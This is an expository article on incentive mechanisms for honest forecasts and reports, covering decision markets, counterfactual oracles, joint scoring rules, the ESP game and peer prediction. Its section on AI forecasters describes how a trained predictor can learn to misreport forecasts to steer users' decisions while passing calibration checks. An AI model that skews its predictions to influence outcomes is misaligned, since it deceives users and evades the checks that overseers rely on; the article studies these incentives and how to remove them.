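The government could avoid the Covid problem by asking for two forecasts, one for what happens with distancing and one for what happens without it. In the simplified example, the honest answers are "few cases" and "many cases", and publishing them does not make either one false. But the government can check only the forecast for the option it chooses.

Suppose a publisher can print one of two books. A forecaster believes that book A has a 60% chance of selling out and book B has a 5% chance. The publisher prints whichever book has the higher stated chance and scores only that forecast. If the forecaster reports honestly, the publisher prints A, and her expected Brier score is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If she reports 0% for A and 5% for B, the publisher prints B, and her expected score rises to −0.05 × 0.95 = −0.0475. Only her forecast for B is scored, and that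 forecast is honest. Her lie about A therefore goes unpenalized, although it cuts the publisher's chance of printing a book that sells out from 60% to 5%.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, can fix it if the client always takes the option that looks best.

Decision markets have a related weakness because an expert can gain by misreporting to steer the decision. Robin Hanson proposed these markets in 1999 as a set of prediction markets, one for each option, in which the client cancels every market except the one for the option it takes. Each expert's reward is the improvement in score over the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and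 wind energy. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns zero because she left that forecast unchanged. If she also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

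#### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show how a client can give a forecaster a strict incentive to report honestly on every option. The client must give each option some chance of being chosen, then divide the forecaster's score by the chance that the chosen option had.

Suppose the publisher prints the better-looking book with probability 99% and the other with probability 1%. An honest forecaster's expected score is

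0.99 × (−0.24/0.99) + 0.01 × (−0.0475/0.01) = −0.2875.

The probabilities of printing each book cancel out of her expected loss, so she can't gain by changing them. If she calls A hopeless, her expected loss on A rises from 0.24 to 0.60, whichever book the publisher then favours.

To keep the forecasts honest, the publisher must sometimes print a book that it expects to fail. Chen and colleagues prove that strictly rewarding honesty about every option requires giving each one, however bad, a positive chance of being chosen. The publisher can make that chance tiny, but then the scores in those rare cases become enormous. If it prints B and B sells out, the honest forecaster's score is −0.9025/0.01, or about −90. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns of highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for the client. The client must also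 follow the draw when it picks a terrible option, which Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers unrealistic for many human decision makers.

#### Paying for success

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *decision scoring rules* (2020) tie the expert's reward to how well the client does. In the simplest version, the publisher pays the forecaster a dollar if the book it prints sells out. If she reports honestly, the publisher prints A and she earns 60 cents on average. If she gets B printed instead, she earns an average of 5 cents. She therefore has a reason to steer the publisher to the best book, but no reason to report her exact probability, because reporting 90% for A would also earn her 60 cents on average.

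When the outcome is either success or failure, the publisher can solve this by paying the forecaster a dollar if the book sells out and subtracting her forecast's squared error (the Brier score) whether or not it does. If the book has probability p of selling out, an honest forecaster expects p − p(1 − p) = p². Her expected reward is 0.36 for A and 0.0025 for B, so she wants the publisher to print A. Once it does, any misreport about A lowers her expected reward. The dollar bonus makes the rule asymmetric, so Othman and Sandholm's theorem does not apply.

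When outcomes are more complicated, the reward for accuracy might outweigh the reward for a good result. Boeken and colleagues prevent this by keeping the reward for accuracy smaller than the smallest difference in expected value between any two options, so the client has to know a lower limit for that difference.

Any such method also requires the client to put a value on every outcome. A publisher can count sales, but a city choosing between two transport plans would have to weigh journey times against noise and pollution. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the client values or its ability to report those values honestly. The forecaster still has no strict incentive to be accurate about the options the client rejects. This may not matter if the client only wants to know what to do. Chen and colleagues show that, for a broad class of preferences, the client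 can elicit a single expert's honest recommendation without choosing among the options at random.

### Two proposals for AI forecasters

Some researchers have suggested making powerful AI systems safer by limiting them to answering questions. They call such a system an *oracle*. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers, so its designers need to remove any reward for doing so.

#### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

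*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether people will see the answer. Usually they will, and the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before they read it. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. The oracle is rewarded only for hidden answers, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

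That prediction may be wrong once people do read it. Suppose the fundraising campaign has a 50% chance of success when nobody sees a forecast. The counterfactual oracle predicts 50%, donors read this, and the chance rises to 55%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same effect when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because publication changed the profits. For example, a company with a correct counterfactual forecast of 6 earned 7.8 once the forecast was published.

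*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants the prediction to prevent itself from coming true. It also describes a variant in which the answers are hidden only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring and optimizes only its reward for the current question. The system must also be able to measure the outcome when nobody reads the forecast. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even when the forecast stays hidden. If people respond to a hidden forecast by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict the outcome in a world where they have read the second oracle's forecast.

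#### Scoring predictors against one another

Hudson's *joint scoring rules* let a decision maker read the forecasts and always take the best option. At least two predictors give a probability for each option. Each predictor's reward is its own score under a strictly proper rule minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. A predictor that steers the decision maker towards an easily predicted option gains nothing, because the other predictors' scores rise too.

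Suppose the publisher asks two predictors and prints the book with the highest chance that either of them states. If both are honest, it prints A and both expect a reward of zero. If both call A hopeless and tell the truth about B, it prints B and both still expect zero. Either predictor could then gain by telling the truth about A, because the publisher would print A and the honest predictor would expect a score of −0.24 against the other's −0.60, for a reward of 0.36. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes its preferred option and all the predictors are honest about it. Among symmetric rules, only those with rewards that add up to a constant can achieve this.

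The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. This matters because the expert in the solar example profited by steering the company towards the option on which the forecast she was competing with was wrong. The result also requires the predictors to reach an equilibrium and the client to follow its decision rule when they disagree, which may mean ignoring the more pessimistic predictor.

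Hudson tested the method on small neural networks with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, where the predictions affected which action a simulated client took. The training deliberately took this influence into account. With ordinary scoring, accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving, whereas both kept improving with joint scoring. Joint scoring also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The version that compared two different predictions from the same network did this faster than training that ignored the influence.

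*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random choice, proxy outcomes and joint scores as interchangeable parts of a larger mechanism. Each is a way to judge advice by something the advice does not determine, or to get information about every option.

### Does this apply to present language models?

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of existing text, and the usual training loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. The predictions can't change that text, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI trained only on historical data may not learn to consider the effects of its predictions. Even repeated training on new results can lead to honest forecasts, if each round treats the latest results as fixed. In the fundraising example, 80% of campaigns succeed when the model starts by reporting 100%, so it next reports 80%. The success rate then falls to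 70% and then to 65%, and the reports approach 60%.

Developers increasingly reward models for live results as well, which is a reason for concern. If donors see the forecasts before the campaign ends, reports of 100% will score better on average than reports of 60%, so reinforcement learning will favour them even if the model has no plan to influence donors. Hudson lists other ways the problem could arise, including when models compete or when a model searches for the prediction with the best expected score. A model trained on historical data might also start to use its influence once people act on its forecasts.

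Both views can be right about different kinds of training. A reward for forecasting events that are already over creates no incentive to influence them, and neither does a reward for live forecasts that nobody sees. The risk is greater for an assistant whose users follow its advice and whose reward depends on how accurately it predicted the results. Hudson's experiment shows that this incentive can shape a trained predictor. But the experiment used a small network whose training was set up to exploit its influence, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in large language models.

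Advice about options seems the more serious case. One forecast has little effect on most public events, and the less it affects the outcome, the smaller the error. But a false forecast about an option that the user then rejects carries no penalty, however large the error. Such forecasts are also harder to detect. If a model reports 100% for campaigns that succeed 80% of the time, an ordinary calibration check will find the error. But a model that falsely calls book A hopeless and correctly gives book B a 5% chance will look perfectly calibrated on the books that the publisher prints. To detect such errors, the publisher would have to print some of the books that the model advised against.

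## Paying two people for matching answers

Every method described so far needs someone to observe an outcome at least some of the time. Output agreement instead uses a second person's answer in place of the outcome, so a participant earns the most by predicting that answer.

### The procedure

The organiser chooses a query, a set of permitted answers, a measure d of the distance between two answers, and a payment h that falls as the distance grows. The distance must be zero for identical answers and positive for different ones. Two people then answer separately. If their answers are a₁ and a₂, each receives h(d(a₁, a₂)).

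Waggoner and Chen use "query" to mean a rule that gives the correct answer for each set of beliefs a participant might hold. If the query is about next year's snowfall, a meteorologist's answer is a single number of metres based on everything they have observed. The organiser wants only that number, so they don't have to collect the observations.

For the transcription job, the distance can be the *edit distance*, the number of letters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other. If one person hears "fifteen" and the other hears "fifty", the distance is 3. If each person is paid one dollar minus a cent per edit, both get 97 cents. Suppose the speaker mentions a woman called Niamh, and one transcriber knows the Irish spelling but expects her partner to write "Neve". The two spellings are four edits apart, so she expects to lose four cents if she writes the correct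 one.

If the query asks for a probability, the organiser can pay a fixed sum minus the squared difference between the two reports. This is the Brier score with the partner's report in place of the outcome. A participant's best report is therefore the average report she expects from her partner, given what she has seen.

The ESP game, in which two strangers try to type the same word about an image, fits this description only roughly. Players have two and a half minutes to agree on up to 15 images, and they can type as many words as they like for each. They score once the same word is on both lists, even if their other words differ. Waggoner and Chen (2013) point out in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that this weakens the incentives, because a player who has typed enough relevant words loses nothing by adding irrelevant ones.

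### Woodcock, bird or creature

A player who recognises a woodcock can type "woodcock", "small bird" or "creature". All of these are true, but they use different amounts of what she knows. Waggoner and Chen describe the difference with partitions. To answer in less detail, she merges some of the groups of states that she can tell apart, and gives the answer that would be correct for someone who knew only which merged group contained the true state. If Π̂ is the merged partition and T is the query, her report in state ω is

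T(Pr[· | Π̂(ω)]),

the correct answer for the beliefs that this coarser knowledge supports. Waggoner and Chen call this strategy Π̂-*specific*.

Such an answer can be vague, but it has to be true and consistent. On 2 August she may report the month or only the season, but not that it is spring. If she says "summer" on 2 August, she must also say "summer" on 3 August. Reporting truthfully means using her full partition. If she merges all the states into one group, she reports from the prior and ignores what she has seen.

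Mathematicians call the common-knowledge partition the *meet* of the two players' partitions. The meet puts two states in the same group if at least one player can't tell them apart, and it merges any groups that share a state. Suppose there are three states, and one player can only tell state 1 from the other two. If her partner can tell all three apart, the meet is her own partition, and it is common knowledge whether the state is 1. If he can only tell state 3 from the other two, the meet puts all three states in one group, because she can't tell state 2 from state 3 and he can't tell state 1 from state 2. The players then have no common knowledge beyond the prior, even though each has learned something.

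### The equilibrium in common knowledge

Waggoner and Chen's first theorem covers any query with a single correct answer for each set of beliefs. If the payment strictly falls as the distance between the two players' answers grows, there is a strict equilibrium in which both give the answer that is correct given their common knowledge.

In every state, each player knows which group of the meet contains the true state, because that group is made up of whole groups from her own partition. Both players can therefore work out the query's answer for that group, and they get the same answer because they share a prior. The distance between their reports is then zero, so both receive the highest possible payment. If either player alone gave a different answer, the distance would be positive and she would earn less.

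This argument would work for any shared answer that depends only on common knowledge, correct or not, including the letter "a" for every image. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected that players might post such a strategy on a popular website, so they designed the game to make it hard to use. The server started games only every 30 seconds, so that friends who logged in together would rarely be paired, and it never paired two players with the same internet address. If the average time to reach agreement suddenly dropped, the server could replace many partners with recordings of earlier games, which would not contain the agreed letter.

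The common-knowledge answer is also the truthful one when both players have the same information and know that they do. It can also be truthful when they have different information, if the answer doesn't depend on what only one of them knows. For example, a birdwatcher and a beginner who can both recognize a bird can truthfully answer "Is there a bird in this picture?", although only the birdwatcher could name the species.

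If one player knows everything the other knows and more, only the better-informed player has to leave information out of their answer, as Ruth did in the essay example. If each player knows something the other doesn't, both may have to leave out what only they know. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium in which answers contain more detail than common knowledge, unless it makes assumptions about the participants' information.

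### Three cards

An example from Waggoner and Chen shows how players might reason from honest answers to an equilibrium. Suppose a machine draws one of three cards. Card 1 has a star and comes up with probability 0.40. Cards 2 and 3 have triangles and come up with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. Clara learns only whether the card is card 1, so she always knows the symbol. Hugo learns only whether it is card 3. The meet has all three cards in one group, so the players' common-knowledge probability of a star is 0.40.

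Suppose first that the organiser asks for the probability of a star and charges each player the squared difference between their reports. If Clara is honest, she reports 1 for card 1 and 0 otherwise. When Hugo learns that it isn't card 3, he thinks card 1 has probability 0.40/0.75, or 0.533, so he expects Clara's report to average 0.533 and reports that. But if Clara foresees this, she should report 0.533 when she sees the star. When she sees a triangle, card 2 has probability 0.35/0.60, or 0.583, so she expects Hugo to report 0.533 with probability 0.583 and 0 otherwise, and she should report the average, 0.311. Hugo should then adjust his reports in response, and so on.

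| Step | Report for card 1 | Report for card 2 | Report for card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara is honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hugo's best reply | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0 |
| Clara's best reply | 0.533 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Hugo's best reply | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.311 |
| Clara's best reply | 0.430 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Hugo's best reply | 0.407 | 0.407 | 0.380 |

Each time Clara's turn comes, the difference between her two reports shrinks to 2/9 of its previous size, while their average, weighted by how often she gives each, stays at 0.40. Both players' reports therefore approach 0.40 for every card. This earns them more, because the average squared difference between their reports is 0.187 when both are honest and zero when both report 0.40. The organiser does worse, because Clara's honest report would always have been exactly right.

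The players do all of this in their heads before either answers. Waggoner and Chen call it player inference. They use it to work out where two perfectly rational players would end up if their first thought was to answer honestly, and they don't claim that people really reason this way.

#### The same cards with a different question

Now suppose the organiser asks which symbol is more likely to be on the card and pays a dollar if the answers match. Clara's honest answer is the symbol she sees. If she gives it, Hugo's best reply is also his honest answer. He should say "star" unless he sees card 3, because when he doesn't see card 3, Clara will say "star" with probability 0.533. But when Clara sees a triangle, Hugo is more likely to have card 1 or 2 in mind than to know that it is card 3, and he will say "star" with probability 0.583. She should therefore say "star" too. If Clara always says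 "star", Hugo should as well, even when he sees card 3.

Both players now always say "star", which is an equilibrium, even though the card has a triangle 60% of the time. When it is card 3, both know that "star" is wrong. Always saying "triangle", the common-knowledge answer, is also an equilibrium, but reasoning from honest answers doesn't lead to it.

The players' pay rises with each change of strategy. Honest answers match 65% of the time. If Clara always says "star" while Hugo stays honest, they match 75% of the time, and if both always say "star", they always match. Both players receive the same payment, so a change that is better for one is better for both. Waggoner and Chen use this in their 2013 paper to show that players who reason this way always get as close as one likes to an equilibrium, because the payment has a maximum and so can't keep rising by more than a tiny amount. But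 that equilibrium may be a bad one for the organiser.

### Averages converge, likeliest answers may not

Waggoner and Chen prove that the outcome of the first version of the card game holds more generally. If the query asks for the mean of a quantity and the payment falls with the squared distance between the two reports, a chain of best replies that starts from either player's honest report always ends at the common-knowledge mean. This covers probabilities, since a probability is the mean of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The result also holds for several numbers at once, such as the coordinates of the best place for a new hospital.

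The proof relies on a 1998 theorem by the economist Dov Samet, but the card game shows the main idea. Each best reply replaces the partner's reports with their average over the states the player can't tell apart. Averaging preserves the overall mean and reduces the spread, unless the reports were already equal in those states. The process can therefore settle only on reports that neither player would change by averaging, and those are the same throughout each common-knowledge group. Since the mean has not changed, each group's report must be its common-knowledge mean.

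Medians and modes have no such guarantee. The mode is the most likely value, and the median here is the value with the smallest expected distance from the truth. Waggoner and Chen show that with three or more states, no choice of distance and payment always leads the reasoning to the common-knowledge median or mode.

To see why, suppose one player always knows the answer and reports it honestly. The other player is then paid by an ordinary scoring rule, with her partner's report as the outcome. For her to give the common-knowledge answer, that rule has to be strictly proper for the median or mode, so that her best reply is the median or mode of her partner's report. When only two values are possible, the median and the mode are both the more likely value. But if Clara and Hugo each reply with the symbol the other is more likely to say, they both end up saying "star".

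With 100 cards, the result can be much worse than with three. Suppose only card 1 has a star, and each card is very slightly less likely to be drawn than the one before. Clara can recognise cards 1 and 100, but she confuses 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on. Hugo confuses 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on. If Clara starts by answering honestly, Hugo says "star" for cards 1 and 2, because card 1 is the likelier of the two. Clara then also says "star" for cards 2 and 3, Hugo adds cards 3 and 4, and after about a hundred steps both say "star" for every card, which is right about 1% of the time.

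The choice of distance matters even if the organiser asks for a probability. Suppose Clara and Hugo report the probability of a star, but each is penalised by the absolute difference between their reports instead of the squared difference. Each person's best reply is then the median of the reports they expect from their partner. Hugo first replies 100% unless he sees card 3. Clara's best reply to that is always 100%, and Hugo's best reply to Clara is then always 100% too. Absolute error also pushed the lone forecaster towards extreme reports.

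### When nearly everything is shared

A little noise can destroy common knowledge, which makes convergence to it less reassuring. Suppose half of a set of pictures show a dog, and each of two players independently sees correctly 99% of the time. A player who thinks she sees a dog is 99% sure that there is one and 98% sure that her partner saw one too. But neither player can rule out that the other made a mistake, so the meet has only one group, and their common knowledge is only that half the pictures show dogs.

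If the organiser asks for a probability and pays according to the squared distance between the two players' reports, a player who sees a dog expects an honest partner to report about 97% on average, so her best reply is to lower her own report from 99% to 97%. Each further step of this reasoning multiplies the difference between the reports for "dog" and "no dog" by 0.96, moving both players towards reporting 50% for every picture. In any equilibrium, a player must give the same report whether or not she sees a dog, because each best reply would shrink any difference. Getting from 99% down to 75% would take about 17 steps, though, and few people are likely to reason that far.

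If the organiser instead asks "Is it a dog?" and pays for a match, both players can report what they see. A player who sees a dog has a 98% chance of matching if she says so and a 2% chance if she doesn't, so honest reporting is a strict equilibrium. The first theorem guarantees an equilibrium in common knowledge whatever the players' information, but in a favourable case like this one, a more informative equilibrium can also exist.

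*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes output agreement games as disguised guessing games, in which players earn the most by guessing the majority's opinion. Players do have that incentive, but for the dog pictures, what a player saw is also her best guess at the majority's answer. The survey mentions that guessing also produces honest answers from people subject to the false-consensus effect, who wrongly assume that most others share their belief. Such a person gives her own opinion when she tries to guess the majority's.

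### Choosing the question and the participants

An organiser who wants to estimate a quantity that both participants can see fairly well, such as the number of cells in a microscope image, should ask each for a mean and pay them more the smaller the squared distance between their answers. Any incentive to misreport then at least moves their answers towards the one that their common knowledge supports. For plain categories that both can recognise with few errors, paying for exact matches is better because it doesn't reward people for moving their answers slightly away from what they believe. Matching is riskier when the participants have different information, as Clara and Hugo do.

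People who share specialised knowledge can match on more specific answers. Waggoner and Chen suggest recruiting experts in the field, for whom the specialised answer may be common knowledge. Von Ahn and Dabbish similarly proposed "theme rooms" for the ESP game, each for a particular kind of image. In an art room, players might agree on the painter and the title. Students shown photographs of their university's lecturers might type the lecturers' names, whereas strangers would type "man" or "woman".

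Larger groups don't help in the same way. An organiser can compare each participant's answer with that of another chosen at random, and the first theorem still holds, but the equilibrium answers then depend only on what is common knowledge among all the participants. Adding one beginner to a group of birdwatchers, for example, can change the equilibrium answer from "woodcock" to "bird".

Waggoner and Chen suggest that the organiser could also send a trusted person, who always gives the common-knowledge answer, into one game in a thousand, chosen at random. With squared-distance pay, this in theory leaves only one equilibrium, in which every player gives the trusted person's answer. This is because a player's best report is 0.1% of the trusted person's answer plus 99.9% of what she expects from an ordinary partner. In practice, players have very little incentive to move toward the trusted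 answer. If everyone else reports 90% and the trusted person would report 40%, a player's best report is 89.95%. If the organiser pays for exact matches instead, her best report is 90%, the same as everyone else's.

Participants also have to be willing to do the work. Suppose two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time if they make an effort, and toss a coin if they don't. They match 82% of the time if both work, and half the time if either tosses a coin. If a match pays ten cents, working raises a person's expected pay by 3.2 cents when their partner also works, but doesn't raise it when their partner tosses a coin. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) studies how much a requester should pay when the cost of effort varies between people, including when the requester has to learn the distribution of those costs from experience.

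### What players of the ESP game typed

By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played the ESP game and produced more than 50 million labels. Its designers knew that players would start with general words such as "man", so they used *taboo words*. Once a pair had agreed on a word for an image, later pairs could not use it for that image. Each image could have up to six taboo words.

Von Ahn and Dabbish tested whether the labels described the images. They picked 20 images at random from the first 1,023 that had more than five labels. Fifteen people who hadn't played the game typed six words for each image, and for every image their words included at least five of the six labels from the game. Another 15 people looked at the labels and said they would use, on average, 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it. They thought that an average of 0.1 had nothing to do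 with the image. Players were therefore typing true and relevant words, as they would if they answered from common knowledge.

The labels were less impressive as a source of new information. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) examined about 14,500 images from Google Image Labeler, Google's version of the game. Of the 496 images labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man". More than 10% of the taboo words were colours. Players typed "building" more often than "terraced house". They note that a player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak" when "tree", "leaves" or "green" is much more likely to match.

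They also wrote a program that played without seeing the images. It started from the taboo words and used the labels of other images to calculate which word was most likely to come next. When "car" and "suv" were taboo, for example, it tried "wheels" and "vehicle", then matched its human partner on "truck". In 205 games, it matched its partner on 69% of all images and 81% of those with at least one taboo word.

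The program relied on taboo words, which came from earlier players who had seen the image. The published totals imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the images without taboo words. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that later labels added little to earlier ones, but only weak evidence that people could have produced the first label without looking at the image.

Robertson and colleagues also measured how predictable the labels were. For each new label, they took the base-2 logarithm of the probability their model gave it and reversed the sign, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, in bits. An image's first label averaged 9.2 bits and its fifth 7.5, so the first was about as hard to guess as one of 590 equally likely words, and the fifth as one of 180. Players had more specific words available but tried the obvious ones first, so the words a player typed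 for an image became less predictable, rising from 8.7 bits for the first to 11.7 for the fifth and later ones.

#### Paying more for rarer words

Google tried to encourage specific labels by giving 50 to 150 points for a match, depending on the word. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) describes these rewards as inversely proportional to how often people used the word, and as a partial correction to the problem. Robertson and colleagues found only a weak link between a word's score and its rarity. Their program chose the same first word 95% of the time when playing for points as when playing for matches.

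The range of scores was probably too narrow anyway to make players prefer less likely words. Suppose a player can type only one word, and thinks her partner will type "tree" with probability 60% and "oak" with probability 5%. She will prefer "oak" only if it earns more than 12 times as many points, and Google's highest score was three times its lowest. Robertson and colleagues proposed giving points in proportion to bits, so that "red" would earn little for an image that already had the labels "sunset" and "sky". But bits grow slowly as probability falls, so a word with a probability of 1 in 4,096 would earn just three times as much as one with a probability of 1 in 16. Their other proposals included a delay of perhaps ten seconds before a common word like "black" could count as a match.

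In the real game, players can type many words, so the order also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) models a player who first decides how hard to think, then in which order to type the words she comes up with. With low effort, her words come only from the most common ones for the image, and with high effort, from all of them. If every match earns the same points and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type their most common words first. If players care more about matching on rare words than about speed, both should start with their rarest words. High effort can then also be an equilibrium, for instance when each word earns a fixed number of points more than the word just above it in frequency, and word frequencies follow the steeply falling pattern usual in English.

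To use this scheme, the organiser would need to know in advance which words suit an image, which is the information the game is meant to collect. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and correcting them after more people have played. Waggoner and Chen object that the model restricts players' strategies in ways specific to this game. The model does explain why the same people might type "tree" under one scoring system and "oak" under another.

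### A comparison with ordinary labelling

*Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games* (Huang and Fu, 2012) tested whether a matching game produces better answers than simply asking, using sentences instead of images. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 150 workers rated 20 pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 for similarity in meaning. Each worker received five cents. Groups of 30 used different versions of the task. Huang and Fu counted a rating as high-quality if it was less than one point from a reference rating.

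In the full game, a worker earned 5 points for matching a partner exactly, earned 2 points for being one step away, and lost 5 points for a bigger gap. Several matches in a row earned larger rewards. The partner's answers came from an earlier worker, although the website simulated a connection between two people.

| Version of the task | High-quality ratings |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 59% |
| Feedback on agreement with an earlier worker | 62% |
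| Feedback and an apparent live partner | 64% |
| Feedback, points and a leaderboard | 69% |
| All of these together | 68% |

The full game did significantly better than plain rating (p = 0.002). Most of the gain came from the points and the leaderboard, since adding an apparent live partner made no significant difference. Players also enjoyed the full game more, and 37% of them said they would do the task again without pay, compared with 7% of those who did the plain rating.

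The reference ratings were averages of five other Mechanical Turk workers' answers. Huang and Fu left out the five sentence pairs on which their own workers' most common answer differed from the reference, though they report similar results for all 20 pairs. The game therefore brought people closer to what a typical worker would say. For sentence similarity, that may be as good a standard as any. But we can't tell from this test whether the points would have led someone who understood a sentence better than most workers to give a worse answer.

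## Drawing out private beliefs when no answer will be known

An organiser who pays for matching answers gets what the participants know in common. Often the organiser wants more, such as the opinion of the one person who noticed something the others missed. Waggoner and Chen prove two limits on what any payment can achieve when the organiser never sees an outcome.

### Why nobody can guarantee an expert's honesty

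The example of the two essay readers shows why the first limit holds and no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium more detailed than common knowledge without assumptions about the participants' information. Ruth's honest report is 90% if a book is invented and 15% if every book is real. Daniel can't tell the two kinds of essay apart, so any report he might make is as likely for one kind as for the other. Suppose the university pays Ruth by any formula based on her report and Daniel's. Each report she could make then has the same expected payment in both cases, so a report that is best in one case is also best in the other. Honesty therefore can't be strictly best, because 90% would have to be her only best report when a book is invented and 15% her only best report when every book is real.

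The general proof applies the same argument to any question whose truthful answer depends on what a participant has seen, in the case where one participant sees it and the others see nothing. The argument holds even if the university knows exactly what Ruth looks for and how often she finds it, and uses all of that in the formula. A partner who has seen something related would help. If Daniel noticed a flat style that is more common in essays with invented books, his reports would vary with Ruth's findings, and the university could pay her for predicting his reports.

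### Why ignoring the evidence is always an option

The second limit concerns uninformative equilibria, in which reports don't depend on what anyone observed. If all the other participants ignore what they observed, your own observation doesn't help you predict their reports, so you lose nothing by ignoring it too. The game then reduces to one without private information, in which people pick reports and receive payments. Waggoner and Chen show that every equilibrium of this simpler game is an uninformative equilibrium of the original one, and vice versa.

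John Nash proved in 1951 that a game with a finite number of choices always has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. Every mechanism with a finite number of permitted reports therefore has an uninformative equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen added in 2013 that the same is true when reports can take any value in a closed, bounded range, such as probabilities from 0 to 1, and payments vary continuously with the reports.

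People don't have to give the same answer in such an equilibrium. If an organiser pays them for disagreeing, they may settle on a fixed split or toss coins. The theorem also doesn't determine how much the equilibrium pays, so an organiser who can't remove it can still try to make it pay less than honesty, and several of the methods below do so.

### Turning a review into a forecast

Suppose a shop wants honest reviews of a new kettle, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer likes a good kettle with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.6. Maya and Tom each buy one and report "like" or "dislike".

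Maya dislikes her kettle. The probability of disliking a kettle is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, of which 0.05 comes from good kettles, so she now thinks hers is good with probability 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. She expects Tom to like his with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. If the shop pays for matching answers, she has a 66% chance of being paid if she writes "like" and a 34% chance if she honestly writes "dislike".

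*Peer prediction* removes this reason to lie. In the original version, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Maya reports only her rating. The shop works out what a reviewer with that rating would expect Tom to report, and scores this forecast against Tom's actual report with a strictly proper rule. If she reports a and he reports b, she receives

S(g(· | a), b),

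where g(b | a) is the probability that Tom reports b when Maya's signal is a. A report of "dislike" becomes a forecast that Tom will like his kettle with probability 0.66, and a report of "like" becomes a forecast of 0.78.

Under the Brier score, with a dollar added so that all payments are positive, Maya receives these amounts:

| Maya's report | Tom reports "like" | Tom reports "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
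| "Like" (forecast 0.78) | 95.2 cents | 39.2 cents |
| "Dislike" (forecast 0.66) | 88.4 cents | 56.4 cents |

If Tom is honest, Maya expects 77.56 cents for writing "dislike" and 76.12 cents for writing "like". Lying lowers her expected payment by 0.0144 dollars, the squared difference between 0.66 and 0.78. She still thinks Tom probably liked his kettle, but honesty now pays more because the shop has already accounted for that. She doesn't have to calculate anything herself if she trusts the shop to do it correctly.

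#### What the shop has to know

Peer prediction requires different ratings to lead to different forecasts, which Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. They show that when two reviewers' signals both depend on the same product's quality, this condition fails only by coincidence. The condition fails for Ruth and Daniel because nothing Ruth finds changes what she expects Daniel to report.

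The shop must also know the probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the reviewers must agree with them. Maya should write "like" whenever she thinks Tom is more than 72% likely to do so, since 72% is halfway between the two forecasts. If friends had already convinced her that the kettle was 80% likely to be good, then after disliking hers she would lower that probability to 50% and expect Tom to like his with probability 75%. She would then do better to lie and write "like". Miller and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for such beliefs before they try the product. Otherwise the rating alone would have to convey what a reviewer expects of others, and Waggoner and Chen point out that two diners may both give a restaurant four stars but expect different ratings from other people, because one is hard to please or especially fond of Chinese food.

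Reviewers can also report one at a time, with the shop scoring each report against the next one. The last reviewer has nobody to predict and so no reason to be honest. The reviewer before her then has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues avoid this by keeping the last three reports secret until all three are in, and scoring those reviewers against one another in a ring.

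#### Paying for the effort of looking

Maya could also review the kettle without trying it. She would then expect Tom to like his with probability 0.75, and her best report would be "like", which earns 81.16 cents on average. Trying the kettle and reporting honestly earns 81.52 cents on average, about a third of a cent more.

Miller and colleagues prove that multiplying all the payments by a large enough number covers any fixed cost of effort. If trying the kettle takes a dollar's worth of Maya's time, the multiplier has to be about 280. The shop can subtract a constant to keep the average payment low, but the gap between the best and worst payments would still be more than 150 dollars. The shop can reduce the effect of luck by scoring Maya against many reviewers and paying her the average.

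#### When agreeing to say "like" pays more

If Maya and Tom both always write "like", whatever they think of the kettles, each earns 95.2 cents. If both are honest, they average 81.5 cents. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is always writing "like", which pays more.

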